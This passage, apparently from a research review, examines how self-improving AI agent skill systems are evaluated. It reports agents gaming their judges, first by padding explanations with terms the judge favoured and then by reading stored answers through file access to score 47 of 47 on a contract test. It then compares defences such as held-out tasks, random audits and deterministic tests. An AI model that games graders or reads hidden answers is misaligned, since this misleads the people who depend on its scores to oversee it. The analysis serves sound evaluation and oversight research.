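In another case, the system learned to pad its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. Agents with file access also found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, while the same skill scored 68.1% without that access. The cheating was exposed because the test happened to contain a faulty case that an agent could pass only by cheating. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose.

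Four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring instructions, tested on 54 code repositories, did not improve its exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five repositories.

The remedy limits how much each edit can change, scans the edit for instructions to read files, and checks that the output format still works. The system then reruns the tasks and reverses any edit that lowers the pass rate. Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds and counts each as a bad change prevented.

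That count is too high. Two rejections came from a limit on examples that was stricter than the one in the editing model's instructions. A third entry is an edit that replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, but according to another part of the paper, the system promoted that edit and a human caught it. Six more were reversals after the pass rate fell. A language model judges some of the contract tests, so its mistakes affect even a fixed rule that compares pass rates. There was also no comparison run without the checks.

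Rigid checks also reject good work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited a grader that recognised only listed wordings of each answer. Adding equivalent wordings changed 46 grades, all from wrong to right and all on ten of the 41 questions. A curator relying on the original grader would repeatedly mark down any skill that served those ten questions.

### What each design protects against

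Held-out tasks reveal a different fault, skills that fit their training tasks too closely. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared six methods of writing skills on six benchmarks. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Only five of these kept the whole gain on new tasks, while 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Some of this loss is regression to the mean, because the 21 were selected for showing a gain. But the skills also contained visible causes of the loss, such as a rule to create a summary file for every task when only some tasks needed one.

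A language model that read the finished skills put 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the test results. It was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, so reading can help rank finished skills but can't replace running them.

| Design | Protects against | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| More trials | Chance error | Mistakes that the judge repeats |
| Several judges | Mistakes that the judges make independently | Mistakes that they share |
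| Held-out tasks | Lucky scores and skills that fit only the training tasks | Judge errors that also occur on the new tasks |
| Random audits | Judge errors, including favouritism towards particular skills | Rare failures and errors in the trusted results |
| Deterministic tests | Persuasive wording and any fault the test covers | Faults nobody anticipated, and the rejection of unusual correct work |

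Random audits have the broadest coverage, and they can also detect tampering if the auditor examines the original run and not just its recorded score. If an adversary has altered 20 of a skill's 400 results, an audit of 60 random results has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But if a skill does serious damage in 1% of its runs, an audit of 100 random runs has a 37% chance of missing it. A deterministic test that runs every time is better for a known danger of that kind.

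### Does a reused audit set become a target?

A curator that checks every change against the same trusted set is selecting changes by their scores on that set. Even if the grading is perfect, the winning change's score will be partly luck, as it was in Hu and Tang's runs with small test sets.

Wahi describes a similar result for the code judge, whose instructions reached 80% agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune them but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Some of the gap may come from a difference in scoring, because engineers scored the 15 and a model scored the other 39.

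One reply is to keep the audit set out of the loop, as *Who Grades the Grader?* does, but this works only once. If the developers see a poor result, change the system and retest it on the same items, the audit results have begun to influence the system's design.

Another approach is to release as little information as possible. Wahi never shows the editing model the held-out cases and uses their overall pass rate only as a warning. Releasing even a few answers can increase the uncertainty. With 400 trusted tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a single skill a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. If the curator asks 20 yes-or-no questions and lets each answer shape the next version, it could end up testing any of about a million versions. A margin that covers all of them is about 0.15, roughly twice as wide, provided that the curator learns nothing beyond those 20 answers.

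The most reliable remedy is to draw a fresh random sample from new runs for each audit. There is then no fixed set of tasks to memorise, and the audit keeps up with changes in the judge's error rates. This takes a lot of trusted evaluation, since 100 results per round add up to 5,000 over 50 rounds. If the same person grades every sample, the library can still adapt to that person's blind spots, so some of the audits should use a second grader or a different kind of test.
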